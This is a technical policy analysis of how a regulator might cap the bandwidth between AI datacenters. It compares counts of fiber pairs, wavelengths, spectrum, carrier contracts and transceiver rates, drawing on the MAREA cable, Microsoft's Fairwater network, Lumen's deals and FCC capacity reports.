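A limit of 10 pairs in the cable would make the whole cable illegal, although the company doesn't control 240 of its pairs. If the rule counted only the pairs the company controls, the company would have to give up 38, most of which it isn't using. A builder facing such a limit could lay a small cable beside empty ducts and add fiber later without digging a new trench, so the rule would delay the expansion rather than prevent it.

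The company would easily comply with a limit of 10 pairs in use. But if it had the transceivers, it could double its capacity by switching on the other six amplified pairs soon after an inspector left. A 100-day training run like the one Epoch imagined would fit between inspections four months apart. A cap on pairs in use therefore requires permanent monitoring equipment on the line, or inspectors who can arrive at any time.

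Counting amplified pairs would be a reasonable compromise on long routes. A company could keep its unequipped spares, and inspectors would have some time to notice a new amplified pair, because adding one takes physical work at many places. On short routes, the regime could require companies to disconnect spare strands at the panel and seal them, but it couldn't require them to remove individual strands from a cable already in the ground.

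### Shared fiber and several routes

Microsoft compares its AI network to a carpool lane, and Data Center Frontier describes it as separate from general cloud traffic. A rule that counted only the AI fiber would depend on this separation, which is an operating decision that Microsoft can change. The repurposed fiber shows how easily strands move from one use to another. A single strand can also carry AI training traffic on some wavelengths and ordinary cloud traffic on others, and an inspector counting strands could not see the difference.

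Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Copilot agents and AI infrastructure innovations* says the network also links Fairwater with other Azure datacenters, and Converge Digest describes it as linking more than 400 datacenters in 70 regions. Fiber that runs from the Wisconsin campus to an ordinary datacenter in another city may therefore carry training traffic onward to Atlanta. An exemption for cloud fiber would be easy to exploit, so a cap should count every fiber pair that crosses the site boundary.

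However, the cap would then also cover links built for ordinary cloud services. Microsoft said in its older post on dark fiber that it could already support up to 1.6 Pbit/s between datacenters within one region. At 51.2 Tbit/s per pair, that takes 32 pairs, and more with older equipment. The pairs may be spread over several buildings, but a strict limit on pairs could still affect regions that do no large-scale training. One way to avoid this is to apply the cap only to sites above some amount of computing power.

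Operators also bring fiber into a large site by more than one route, so that a single cut can't disconnect it. If Microsoft had six pairs on an eastern route and six on a western one, the site would have 12. The company might call half of them backup, but it could normally use all 12 at once. ServerNews reports that the Fairwater architecture includes a protocol that spreads packets over multiple paths. An inspector should therefore count both routes in full. Because each route needs at least one pair, the lowest practical cap rises from one pair to two, which together could carry about 102 Tbit/s.

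A limit on each link would be easier to get around than a limit on each site. If Wisconsin and Atlanta could have only four pairs between them, Microsoft could run four more pairs from each site to a third datacenter and pass traffic through it. The two sites would then have the equivalent of eight pairs. If the limit covered all pairs leaving a site, Microsoft would gain nothing from this detour, because the pairs to the third datacenter would count too.

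The count also depends on where a site ends. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told Patel that another Fairwater near the first one in Atlanta would be on "that one petabit network". A 1 Pbit/s link needs about 20 fiber pairs at Epoch's rate. None of those pairs count if a single boundary surrounds both datacenters, but they all count if each datacenter has its own boundary, and a cap meant for distant sites would then also restrict links between neighboring ones.

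### How much a pair count can do

The best argument for counting pairs is that fiber is physical, slow to install and hard to move. A company can't create a new route between two cities by changing a setting or signing a document. Zayo says long-haul fiber is complex to build, and is scarce or doesn't yet exist in some of the places where companies are building AI datacenters. Zayo sells fiber and benefits from talk of scarcity, but it is also committing to more than 8,000 miles of new cable. Inspectors would have plenty of warning if a route still had to be built.

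A company could add capacity much faster on a route with spare fiber. Microsoft could use strands it had bought years earlier, and part of Zayo's project adds capacity in 10 markets where Zayo already has a network. A company with rights to idle pairs only has to equip them, and other companies can lease pairs from a carrier. A regime that starts counting now would need a complete inventory of existing fiber before it could rely much on slow construction as a safeguard.

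A cap on fiber pairs would be most effective against very large expansions. If the estimate of 300 Tbit/s growing to 10 Pbit/s is right and applies to one link, Microsoft can't reach the higher figure by improving its equipment alone. Six pairs would each have to carry about 1,700 Tbit/s, more than 20 times what one pair can carry with the 1.6 Tbit/s wavelengths described earlier. A cap of 20 pairs would block most of that growth, but even one pair is enough for two sites to train a one-trillion-parameter model.

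Fiber pairs are easy to measure if the rule counts connected or amplified pairs at declared places, and harder to measure if it counts pairs in use. The unit suits companies that build or lease whole pairs, but not those that rent wavelengths from a carrier, because the carrier can put several customers on the same pair. Its main weakness is that a company can raise the capacity of each pair without changing the fiber. An inspector who finds 20 pairs at a site can rule out a 10 Pbit/s link using today's equipment, but can't tell whether the site is using 1 Tbit/s or 1,000 Tbit/s.

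## Counting lit wavelengths on the MAREA cable

The MAREA cable is a good test case for a cap on lit wavelengths because the equipment at its ends has changed several times while its number of fiber pairs has stayed the same. It runs about 6,600 kilometers under the Atlantic between Virginia Beach and Bilbao. Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and the carrier Telxius built it, and Microsoft (2017) announced its completion with a capacity of up to 160 Tbit/s. It has eight fiber pairs. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft and Facebook own two each and Telxius owns three. Amazon's cloud division acquired one from Telxius in 2019 through an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right to use fiber that the carrier still owns.

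MAREA carries general cloud and internet traffic, and no public source describes it as a link for training. It is useful here because of the trials run on it. In *ICE6 Trial on MAREA Trans-Atlantic Cable Yields Two Record Results* (Bennett, 2021), a post for the equipment maker Infinera, Facebook's Steve Grubb says every vendor of submarine transponders has tried its technology on this cable. The results come from companies with equipment to sell, but they can be compared fairly because the trials all used the same cable.

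### Fewer and faster wavelengths

The cable's designers planned for 20 Tbit/s on each pair with wavelengths of about 200 Gbit/s, according to Optica (2021), so a full pair needed about 100 wavelengths. In 2018, Microsoft, Facebook and the equipment maker Acacia sent 400 Gbit/s on one wavelength, as Capacity Media reported. Infinera reached 700 Gbit/s per wavelength in the trial that Bennett describes, or 650 Gbit/s with the safety margin that a working service needs. In 2025, Telxius and Ciena announced 1.3 Tbit/s on one wavelength.

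| Equipment | Rate of one wavelength | Wavelengths needed for 20 Tbit/s | Capacity of ten wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 200 Gbit/s | 100 | 2 Tbit/s |
| Acacia, 2018 | 400 Gbit/s | 50 | 4 Tbit/s |
| Infinera, 2021, with margin | 650 Gbit/s | 31 | 6.5 Tbit/s |
| Ciena, 2025 | 1.3 Tbit/s | 16 | 13 Tbit/s |

The capacity of a whole pair grew much more slowly. Infinera's 2018 equipment reached 26.2 Tbit/s and its 2021 equipment 28 Tbit/s with margin. The larger totals that people quote for the cable are such results multiplied by eight pairs, so they describe what it could carry with that equipment on every pair. The Fast Mode gives 200 Tbit/s, which Epoch AI also cites, and Data Center Dynamics reports Grubb's estimate of 224 Tbit/s. Lightwave's *Infinera, Facebook achieve 700-Gbps per wavelength transmission on MAREA submarine cable* noted that some of the fiber was still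 unlit.

A pair carrying 28 Tbit/s needs only 43 wavelengths at 650 Gbit/s each, so the count fell by more than half while capacity rose by 40 percent. Operators have their own reasons to want this, since Grubb says the 28 Tbit/s option takes 60 percent less equipment than the boxes previously needed for 24 Tbit/s. A cap of 100 wavelengths per pair would have matched the cable's design in 2017 and restricted nothing afterwards. A cap of ten would have let a company go from 2 to 13 Tbit/s through ordinary upgrades, without trying to evade the rule.

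The regulator could lower the cap as devices improve, but companies don't all upgrade at once. Under the same ten-wavelength cap, an operator with the original equipment would get 2 Tbit/s and a competitor with Ciena's would get 13. Many transceivers are also programmable, so counting wavelengths doesn't fix the rate of a single device. Bell Labs' *ICE6 800Gb/s* lists the same Infinera device at 800 Gbit/s for distances over 1,000 kilometers and at 400 Gbit/s over 7,500.

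### What the law would mean by "one wavelength"

This question was easy to answer on older networks. Each channel occupies a narrow range of light frequencies, whose width is measured in gigahertz (GHz). *Evolution to flexible grid WDM* (Eisenach, 2013) describes networks that typically had 88 channels spaced 50 GHz apart. A law could have defined a wavelength as one of those 88 positions.

Modern networks follow a more flexible standard, G.694.1, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The standard, *Spectral grids for WDM applications* (2020), allows spacings from 12.5 GHz to 100 GHz and wider. An operator gives each connection a "frequency slot" whose width can be any multiple of 12.5 GHz, as Gonzalez de Dios, Casellas and colleagues explain in *Framework and Requirements for GMPLS-Based Control of Flexi-Grid Dense Wavelength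 Division Multiplexing* (2015). The operator can therefore halve its channel count without losing capacity by replacing every two 50 GHz channels with one 100 GHz channel.

Some devices also split a channel into subcarriers, which Optica describes as multiple independent signals made from a single optical signal. A company that buys such a device would go from one wavelength to several if the law counts independent signals, but would still have one if the law counts lasers. Using the standard's term for the signal in a channel wouldn't settle this, because that term covers a single carrier, a group of carriers or a group of subcarriers.

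Operators group channels too. In *Sub-Nyquist Field Trial Using Time Frequency Packed DP-QPSK Super-Channel* (2015), engineers sent 975 Gbit/s between Sydney and Melbourne as a "super-channel", a set of closely packed signals that together took up 200 GHz. An inspector could count this as one channel, as four positions on the old 50 GHz grid, or by the number of signals inside it. Gonzalez de Dios and colleagues say operators should be able to manage a group of channels as a single entity, even if the channels are not next to each other. A single entry in a company's records may therefore stand for several channels on the fiber.

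A trial in Japan went furthest in raising the capacity of each wavelength. In *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission*, Kawai, Shibahara and colleagues (2024) sent more than 12 Tbit/s on each wavelength over 1,017 kilometers, using a fiber with 12 light-carrying cores. They used research equipment, though on an installed cable. If it became a product, ten wavelengths would carry over 120 Tbit/s.

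### Capping the spectrum in gigahertz

A drafter could avoid these definitions by limiting the total spectrum that a site's signals occupy. A block of 100 GHz then counts as 100 GHz whether it contains one signal, eight subcarriers or a group.

This works better because faster channels are generally wider. A transceiver sends light as a series of symbols that each represent several bits, and a signal with 100 billion symbols per second takes up roughly 100 GHz. Acacia's 400 Gbit/s signal had nearly 70 billion symbols per second. *Trans-Atlantic Real-Time Field Trial* (Dominic, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) reports 100.4 billion for Infinera's 700 Gbit/s signal. The experiment in *First Single-Carrier Transmission at Net Data Rates of 1.6 Tb/s* (2024) used 300 billion, and its figures imply that the signal occupied about 307 GHz.

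The alternative is to put more bits in each symbol, and noise limits how far that can go. The mathematician Claude Shannon found the maximum rate at which anyone can send data without errors through a noisy channel. For light in a fiber it is

C = 2B log₂(1 + SNR),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the spectrum in hertz, and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. The 2 is there because light has two polarizations, or orientations, and each can carry its own data. The C band is up to about 4.8 THz (4,800 GHz) wide. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, the signal is about 31.6 times as strong as the noise, so

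2 × 4.8 THz × log₂(32.6) ≈ 48 Tbit/s.

That is about 10 bits per second for each hertz. Doubling the spectrum doubles the capacity, but doing the same within the existing spectrum would take a signal about 1,060 times as strong as the noise, 34 times the original ratio. Operators can't reach that ratio by raising the laser power, because strong light distorts its own signal in ordinary glass.

MAREA's records fit this pattern. Lightwave's *Infinera touts submarine network spectral efficiency records* (2018) reports a spectral efficiency of 6.21 bits per second per hertz for the 26.2 Tbit/s trial, which implies that the signals occupied about 4.2 THz. Telxius and Ciena reported 7.0 bits per second per hertz in 2025. In seven years, the record spectral efficiency rose by 13 percent, while the record rate per wavelength more than tripled, from 400 Gbit/s to 1.3 Tbit/s. A cap of 1,000 GHz of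 spectrum would have allowed about 6.2 Tbit/s in 2018 and 7 Tbit/s in 2025. Optica says that all subsea cables are now close to the Shannon limit, so further gains in spectral efficiency should be small.

Distance matters more. Infinera's 2018 equipment achieved 6.21 bits per second per hertz across the Atlantic but only 4.46 over 13,210 kilometers, about twice the distance. Converge Digest reported that a trial by Altibox Carrier and Ciena exceeded 9 on a much shorter cable between Norway and Britain. Most AI campuses that might train together are far closer to each other than Virginia is to Spain, so relying on transatlantic figures would lead a drafter to set the limit too high.

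Acacia reports a trial on Microsoft's Amitié cable with wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s spaced 150 GHz apart, or 5.3 bits per second per hertz. At that rate, the 10 Tbit/s limit used earlier for Epoch AI's network corresponds to 1,875 GHz, or 12 whole wavelengths. *First Single-Carrier Transmission at Net Data Rates of 1.6 Tb/s* also reports sending 2.4 Tbit/s on one wavelength over 1,210 kilometers, at 7.8 bits per second per hertz. A company that upgraded to that laboratory system could send 28.8 Tbit/s under a cap of 12 wavelengths, but about 14.6 Tbit/s under a cap of 1,875 GHz. A cautious drafter could assume 10 bits per second per hertz from the start and set the limit at 1,000 GHz. That would hold the best equipment to 10 Tbit/s but limit a company with Acacia's spacing to only about half of that.

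The rule would have to add up the spectrum on every fiber pair that leaves the site, or a company could reuse the same frequencies on another pair. As with a cap on pairs, it would also have to count each core separately. Kawai and colleagues sent 389 Tbit/s within 4.65 THz, or 84 bits per second per hertz, which no single core could approach. The rule also shouldn't be limited to one band. TelecomTalk's *Winning the AI Race With Scalable Intelligent Optical Line Systems*, an industry article, says that widened C and L bands together offer 11.6 THz and up to 104 Tbit/s on one pair.

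Spectrum is also a finer unit than wavelengths. The smallest slot in the standard is 12.5 GHz, which carries about 67 Gbit/s at Acacia's spectral efficiency. Synchronous training of Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 1 Tbit/s, or 15 such slots, so a drafter can set a limit just below that. But the low-communication version of that training needs only 0.1 Gbit/s, and a single slot can carry several hundred times as much.

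### Telling data from noise

Operators already measure the light on their lines with a monitor at the line equipment, which diverts a small part of the light and records its strength at each frequency. An inspector could use the operator's monitor or attach another, and neither would reveal the content of the traffic. The readings are a good measure of occupied spectrum but a poorer measure of the number of wavelengths, because closely packed channels can look like one wide block.

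The remaining details are in the operator's network management system, which normally lists each channel's frequency, width and rate, along with the transceivers at both ends. The company being inspected usually keeps these records itself, so an inspector should compare them with the monitor's readings.

Some of the light may be noise that the operator has added on purpose. Switching channels on or off changes the total power in the fiber, which can cause the amplifiers to disturb the remaining channels. Many operators prevent this by filling unused spectrum with optical noise and removing it wherever they add a channel. A fiber pair with one working wavelength can therefore look almost full on a monitor. Counting all lit spectrum would penalize this ordinary practice, but exempting noise would require a way to confirm that the light carries no data. An inspector could trace the multiplexer's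 inputs to see which come from transceivers and which from a noise source. A suitable receiver should also be able to distinguish a data signal from noise by its regular timing, without decoding it.

Speed is a bigger problem, because an operator can light a dark channel in minutes if the transceivers are already in place. On a 360-kilometer line in Facebook's network, adding seven wavelengths took about 11 minutes. Filling the spectrum with noise makes this faster, because the amplifiers don't have to adjust. One test network that used this method restored traffic eight seconds after a failure. A cap on lit wavelengths therefore needs permanent monitors that the operator can't alter, as does a cap on pairs in use.

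A regime that caps spectrum could also require a sealed filter on each fiber at the site boundary that passes only the permitted range of frequencies. If the filter is a fixed optical part with no software settings, the operator can't light a channel outside that range without replacing the filter, and an inspector only has to check the seal. The filter can't enforce a wavelength count, because it doesn't control how the operator divides that range into channels. Regulators have no experience using filters this way, so they would need to test how easily someone could bypass one.

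### Who lights the fiber

The owners of MAREA's pairs can choose their own transceivers. Capacity Media's *Telxius is part of MAREA* describes the cable as an "open" design that works with many kinds of network equipment and is easier to upgrade. When Microsoft lights its own pair, it holds the records of its wavelengths. A carrier that lights the fiber and sells finished wavelengths has its own records, which an inspector can compare with the customer's.

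Converge Digest reports that Telxius also sells managed spectrum on MAREA as "virtual fiber pairs", which are shares of a real pair tailored to each customer. Telxius has to control which frequencies each customer uses so that they don't interfere with one another. It therefore already tracks the quantity that a spectrum cap would limit. For these customers, a regulator could get the figure from Telxius instead of from the company under the cap.

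The cap would be more awkward for a hyperscaler that lights whole pairs. Epoch's example pair carries 64 wavelengths, which take up 9.6 THz at Acacia's spacing, so under a limit of 1,000 GHz the company would leave about nine-tenths of a single pair dark. It could comply with the transceivers it already owns, but it would lose most of the benefit of having its own fiber.

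## Counting contracted capacity in carriers' deals with AI companies

Inspectors could check much of a company's contracted capacity by reading its agreements with carriers and their invoices, without opening a cable or attaching a monitor. But many of the largest deals between carriers and AI companies are for fiber or underground ducts, which have no bit rate.

### What carriers sell

Lumen's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of an American carrier with more than 340,000 route miles of fiber, describes most of the products on the market. Those that leave the least for the customer to do are bandwidth services, such as Ethernet and private lines. The customer buys a rate between two places, say 10 Gbit/s, and the carrier decides how to deliver it. In a wavelength service, the customer gets a whole optical channel at a stated rate. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical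 network* covers Lumen's move to 400 Gbit/s. Lumen and Ciena have also sent 1.2 Tbit/s on one wavelength over 3,050 kilometers.

The other products leave more of the work to the customer. A carrier can sell a range of frequencies on a shared fiber, as Telxius does on MAREA, and let the customer attach its own transceivers. It can also sell dark fiber, often through an indefeasible right of use (IRU). The *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, defines an IRU as an arrangement in which the holder pays upfront for the whole term, such as 5, 10 or 20 years or the remaining life of the asset. Finally, a carrier can sell access to conduit, the buried ducts that protect cables, and the customer pulls its own cable through.

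Finally, a carrier can build and run a network for a single customer, which the industry calls a managed optical fiber network. Rebecca Smith, a marketing executive at Ciena, told RCR Wireless News in March 2026 that such models have existed for years but that AI has led to many variations. The contract might specify a capacity, or it might list fibers and equipment that the customer can later ask the carrier to upgrade.

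A company that wants 10 Tbit/s between two campuses could buy it in any of these forms:

| What the company buys | Bit rate in the contract? | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth service | Yes | 10 Tbit/s |
| 25 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s | Yes | 10 Tbit/s |
| Spectrum | Usually not | About 1,900 GHz |
| Dark fiber | No | One fiber pair |
| Conduit | No | One duct |
| Network managed for one customer | Sometimes | 10 Tbit/s, or a list of fibers and equipment |

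The contracts without a bit rate also leave the most room to add capacity. With the equipment in Epoch AI's example, the company could carry up to 51.2 Tbit/s on its one dark pair. A duct could hold a cable of 144 pairs, which could carry more than 7 Pbit/s. The company would have to buy the cable and the transceivers, but it wouldn't need a new agreement with the carrier.

### Lumen's deals since 2024

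Lumen sells AI companies custom networks called Private Connectivity Fabric. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026), Microsoft uses them to connect its datacenters, and Lumen secured about $8.5 billion of deals with companies including Meta and Amazon's cloud division to help train their AI models.

CNA's *Lumen posts smaller loss as AI boom fuels connectivity demand* (2025) reported that Lumen signed another $1 billion in deals in October 2025, mostly with one unnamed client, bringing its total above $10 billion from 15 or 16 customers. In February 2026, Lumen (2026) announced a further $2.5 billion and a total of nearly $13 billion. New business then slowed, and in its results for the third quarter of 2026, Lumen (2026) reported only $700 million of additional deals in the year to date and a total of over $13.5 billion.

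Nobody can convert these dollars into bits per second. At Epoch's price for digging, $1 billion would pay for about 19,000 kilometers of trench, but the trench's capacity would depend on how many fibers the customer put in it and what equipment it attached to them. Lumen's accounts put dark fiber and conduit in the same revenue category as wavelengths, cloud services and security, as shown in edgar.tools' copy of *Note 4 — Revenue Recognition*. Lumen sets its own expansion target in fiber miles, 47 million between cities by 2028, and warns in its annual report that it calculates fiber miles by internal methods that other companies may not share.

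Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth* reported, when the total had just passed $10 billion, that Lumen expected the existing deals to generate recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million by the end of 2028. If that is an annual figure, collecting $10 billion at $450 million a year would take 22 years. Either the terms are very long or, more likely, the customers pay a large part of the price upfront, as buyers of IRUs do. If they pay upfront, an inspector would find one big payment followed by much smaller ones that would not change when the customer installed faster transceivers.

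Lumen still has to build much of what it has sold, so a regulator could use a register of contracts to learn of a planned link well before anyone could count its fibers at the site boundary. But the cap would need a rule on when a contract starts to count. If contracts count from signing, a company could exceed the cap with a link that doesn't exist yet. Counting them from delivery avoids this, and the regulator could still require companies to report new contracts when they sign them.

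Lumen's customers also buy from its competitors. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, named Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft among the companies working with AT&T on high-capacity connections (Keith, 2026, *AT&T Said It Added Record 769,000 Internet Connections in Third Quarter*). He also said that more than 80 percent of mapped American datacenters are within a mile of AT&T's fiber. A company near its limit with one carrier would often have another nearby, so the regulator would have to collect contracts from every carrier.

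### How the FCC collects capacity figures

The United States already requires some companies to report the capacity they own and lease, but only on undersea cables. Every company licensed to land a cable and every common carrier (a company that offers telecommunications to the public) with capacity on a cable between the United States and another country must file a report each year. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applies, with figures for December 31, 2025 due by the end of March 2026.

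For each cable, a company reports the capacity it owns, adds what it has acquired through IRUs or leases, and subtracts what it has sold through IRUs or leased out. It then divides this net capacity into lit and unlit. All figures are in Gbit/s, to one decimal place. For example, a carrier that owns 20,000 Gbit/s on a cable, has sold IRUs for 6,000 and leases out 2,000 reports net capacity of 12,000 Gbit/s. If it has lit 3,000 of that, it reports the other 9,000 as unlit.

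Lit capacity in these reports includes capacity that the company reserves for its own use or for restoring service after a failure, and idle capacity that is available immediately, so it isn't the same as traffic. This definition is sensible for a cap too, since a company could start using all of that capacity at once.

On U.S.-international submarine cables, a cap on all the capacity companies held would have counted about six times as much as a cap on the capacity they had lit. In the FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*, companies reported net capacity of about 4,676 Tbit/s, of which they had lit 781 Tbit/s, or 16.7 percent. The lit share was 44.7 percent in the Pacific and 5.3 percent on cables to the rest of the Americas.

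When a regulator asks companies that own fiber to report capacity in bits per second, they have to assume some equipment on the unlit part. The FCC clarified in December 2018 that available capacity means everything on the cable, lit and unlit. The reported capacity of one Caribbean cable, Taino-Carib, rose from 120 Gbit/s at the end of 2017 to 40,400 Gbit/s a year later. New equipment may explain some of that, but a 337-fold increase in the year of the clarification suggests that the company mainly changed what it counted. MAREA's reported capacity is public for only one year, when it was 178 Tbit/s. That is between the 160 Tbit/s of the original design and the 224 Tbit/s that Facebook's engineer estimated with newer transceivers. None of the three figures is wrong, because they assume different equipment.

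In August 2025 the FCC decided to require companies to report more than a total. They will have to identify the cable, landing points and manager of each fiber pair or block of spectrum that they buy, sell or lease. They will also have to report whether they own or control the equipment that lights the cable at each end. These additions were not yet in force in February 2026, and in April the FCC sought the White House budget office's approval for them in *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026). The FCC wants the details for national security, not to limit capacity, but a cap on contracted capacity would need the same details for deals that don't specify a bit rate.

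A regulator would learn almost nothing from the system about the links between American AI campuses. It doesn't cover cables on land, and the planned extension to domestic cables would add only undersea ones. A company that buys capacity but is neither a licensee nor a common carrier doesn't have to file. The public would also learn little, since operators requested confidentiality for 57 of the 64 cables in the 2022 data.

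### What the contracts miss

The biggest gap in counting contracted capacity is that it misses links a company builds for itself, like those in Epoch's ring. Any part of Microsoft's AI network that runs over Microsoft's own fiber would also count as zero.

Leased dark fiber appears in a contract, so the regulator could assign each pair a standard rate. If the rule counted every pair as 51.2 Tbit/s, a company could no longer bring its total to zero by leasing fiber instead of wavelengths. But if a company lit only one 400 Gbit/s wavelength on its pair, the rule would count 128 times its real capacity. Such a rule would be a cap on fiber pairs expressed in different units, and it would have the same trouble with limits smaller than one pair.

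The same link can also be covered by more than one contract. Lumen leases a substantial part of its fiber network from other companies. If it uses leased fiber to provide 4 Tbit/s to an AI developer, the developer has a contract with Lumen, and Lumen has another with the fiber's owner. A regulator that added up both would count the link twice. It should count only the capacity delivered to a site, and use the contracts further up the chain to check that figure.

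Subsidiaries create the opposite problem. The FCC generally requires affiliated companies to report separately if they are separate legal entities, and its 2022 list includes both Microsoft Infrastructure Group and Microsoft Operations. With a cap of 10 Tbit/s per legal entity, a parent with five subsidiaries could hold 50 Tbit/s, so the rule would have to combine companies under common control. This would still miss a developer who rents its chips, because the cloud company that owns the datacenter usually buys the link, so the developer has no contract with the carrier. Adding up the contracts for each site, whoever signed them, covers both cases.

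Swaps are harder to find through payments because two carriers may exchange capacity on different routes with little or no money changing hands. Either carrier could then provide its new capacity to a customer. The FCC's method works fairly well for swaps because companies report each cable separately, so a swap lowers a company's figure on one cable and raises it on the other. A regulator who looked only at invoices, or only at a company's total, could miss the swap.

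The bit rate in a contract can be ambiguous because some services have both a committed rate, which the carrier guarantees, and a higher peak rate, which the customer may use for short periods. Training traffic comes in bursts, so a cap should count the peak rate. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B, each site sends 6.5 trillion bits after about 6.2 seconds of calculation. A 10 Tbit/s link sends them in 0.65 seconds and is then idle until the next batch, so its average rate is just under 1 Tbit/s. A contract with a committed rate of 1 Tbit/s and a peak of 10 Tbit/s could therefore support the run at roughly 90 percent of full speed, even if the software hid none of the delay.

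The peak may also change after the company signs. More than 4,000 customers use Lumen's "network as a service" platform, which sells connections on demand. Smith told RCR that carriers' customers also want controls for raising and lowering bandwidth. For services like these, an inspector would need the highest rate the customer can order without a new agreement and the carrier's log of the customer's orders.

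### Two parties with records

Despite these gaps, a contract has an advantage over the physical units because another company keeps its own record of the deal. When a company rents a wavelength, the carrier has the order, the handover test results, the invoices and the repair history. To report 100 Gbit/s instead of 400, the customer would need the carrier to falsify its records too, or hope that nobody compared them. The price is another check, because a 100 Gbit/s service that costs as much as a 400 Gbit/s one would look odd.

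This works only if both sides have to report. If every buyer and seller filed with the FCC, IRU purchases and sales would cancel out across the reports. In the 2022 data, companies reported selling about 316 Tbit/s more through IRUs than they reported buying, and leasing out 121 Tbit/s more than they leased in. Together, these gaps equal 8.5 percent of the capacity they owned. The most likely explanation is that many of the buyers are foreign or private companies that don't have to file. But deliberately leaving out a purchase would have the same effect on the totals, and the FCC's form doesn't ask for the other party's name, so nobody can match the two sides deal by deal.

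As a second check, the FCC used to collect cable operators' own reports of each cable's capacity. In 2022, the operators' figures were within 3.1 percent of what capacity holders said they owned. In the Atlantic, the two totals differed by 0.25 Tbit/s out of 1,271. The FCC has abolished the operators' report as a duplicate, which is reasonable for gathering statistics. But under a cap, companies would gain by reporting less, so the second report would be worth keeping.

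Carriers might also be reluctant to report customers this large. Lumen's $10 billion of deals with sixteen customers average about $625 million each, and its total revenue in 2025 was $12.4 billion. Carriers would therefore need to face penalties of their own. The rules for them could resemble the FCC's, which require a company officer to certify each report and the company to keep supporting records for three years. Under those rules, false information can lead to criminal prosecution.

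A regime could not rely on buying the information. The FCC's *Supporting Statement OMB 3060-1156 Section 43.82 July 2023* (2023) explains that neither the FCC nor the Department of Homeland Security found another source for who holds capacity on each cable. Commercial databases collect figures from the cables' owners, but no company official verifies them. Compulsory reporting costs little. The FCC estimates that it takes each of 133 companies 21 hours a year, or about $89,000 in staff time for all of them. The FCC allows its own staff three hours per report, which may be enough to compile statistics, but a regulator enforcing a cap would need far longer to compare contracts, invoices and equipment.

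### Where a contract cap would work

For bandwidth and wavelength services, contracted capacity is easy to measure and is already in the right unit, bits per second. A regulator could set the limit at 10 Tbit/s, 1 Tbit/s or even the 0.1 Gbit/s that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B might need. That last figure is also the smallest step in the FCC's reports. Faster transceivers wouldn't weaken the limit, because a carrier that replaces four wavelengths with one still sells the customer the same capacity.

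Any company that can run its own equipment could easily avoid the cap, though. At roughly $5,000 per module, the 24 transceivers for 12 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s cost about $120,000. The company would also have to pay for the fiber and its amplifiers, but these are ordinary purchases for a hyperscaler. A cap that covered only services sold at a set bit rate would give companies a reason to switch to dark fiber, where they can add capacity without telling anyone.

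A contract cap fits smaller firms better, because many of them rent finished services and don't have the staff to run a long-distance network. But it may not keep covering them. Fierce Network reports that most buyers of Lumen's custom networks have been hyperscalers, but that "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, have begun to sign up. Smith says regional carriers in Europe have networks that the hyperscalers lack, and that carriers in parts of Asia run managed networks over very long distances. Smith's company sells to both groups, but if Smith is right, a contract cap would cover more of the links in those regions than in the United States.

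Contracts with hyperscalers would be more useful for inspections than for the cap. If carriers had to report every fiber pair, block of spectrum and duct that they provide to a large AI site, inspectors would know which routes to look for. The inspectors would then have to find out what the company had connected to each route.

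## Counting the line rate of installed transceivers

A cap could add up the speeds of the transceivers a company connects to a route. The total would be in bits per second and would cover a link no matter who owned the fiber. But a single transceiver has more than one speed, because some of the bits it sends aren't the user's data and the operator can often change its settings.

Transceivers vary in reach and line rate. The 400ZR and 800ZR specifications, published by an industry group called the Optical Internetworking Forum, let modules from different manufacturers work together. These modules plug into routers and work over links of up to 120 kilometers. Ciena's WaveLogic 6 family covers longer distances. The company's *Introducing WaveLogic 6* describes the Nano, a set of 800 Gbit/s plug-in modules for 10 to 1,000 kilometers, and the Extreme, which sends up to 1.6 Tbit/s on one wavelength.

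### How 400 Gbit/s becomes 478.75

A 400ZR module sends 59.84 billion symbols per second. In each of the light's two polarizations, a symbol is one of 16 combinations of strength and phase, which is enough to represent 4 bits. The two polarizations together carry 8 bits per symbol, so the line rate is

59.84375 billion × 8 = 478.75 Gbit/s.

The user gets 400 Gbit/s of this. The router hands the data to the module at 425 Gbit/s, because the electrical connection between them has error correction of its own. The module strips that out and adds what the signal needs for the trip through the fiber. The rates in OIF's specification break down as follows:

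| Part of the signal | Gbit/s added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| User's Ethernet data | 400.00 | 400.00 |
| Ethernet's own coding | 1.56 | 401.56 |
| Frame labels and checks | 0.93 | 402.49 |
| First layer of error correction, with padding | 27.25 | 429.74 |
| Second layer of error correction | 32.50 | 462.24 |
| Alignment and training symbols | 1.55 | 463.79 |
| Pilot symbols, which help the receiver track the signal | 14.96 | 478.75 |

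An honest company could therefore report the same module as 400, 425 or 478.75 Gbit/s. Under a limit of 10 Tbit/s, it could install 25 modules if the rule counts net rate, but only 20 if it counts line rate. Those 20 modules would deliver a net 8 Tbit/s.

The overhead also varies between devices. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) specifies a different error-correcting code from 400ZR's and a line rate 18.2 percent above the net rate, compared with 19.7 percent for 400ZR.

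| Device | Symbols per second | Bits per symbol | Line rate | Net rate | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400ZR | 59.8 billion | 8 | 478.75 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | Up to 120 km |
| 800ZR | 118.2 billion | 8 | 945.6 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s | Up to 120 km |
| WaveLogic 6 Extreme, fastest setting | 200 billion | More than 8 | More than 1.6 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 736 km in a trial |

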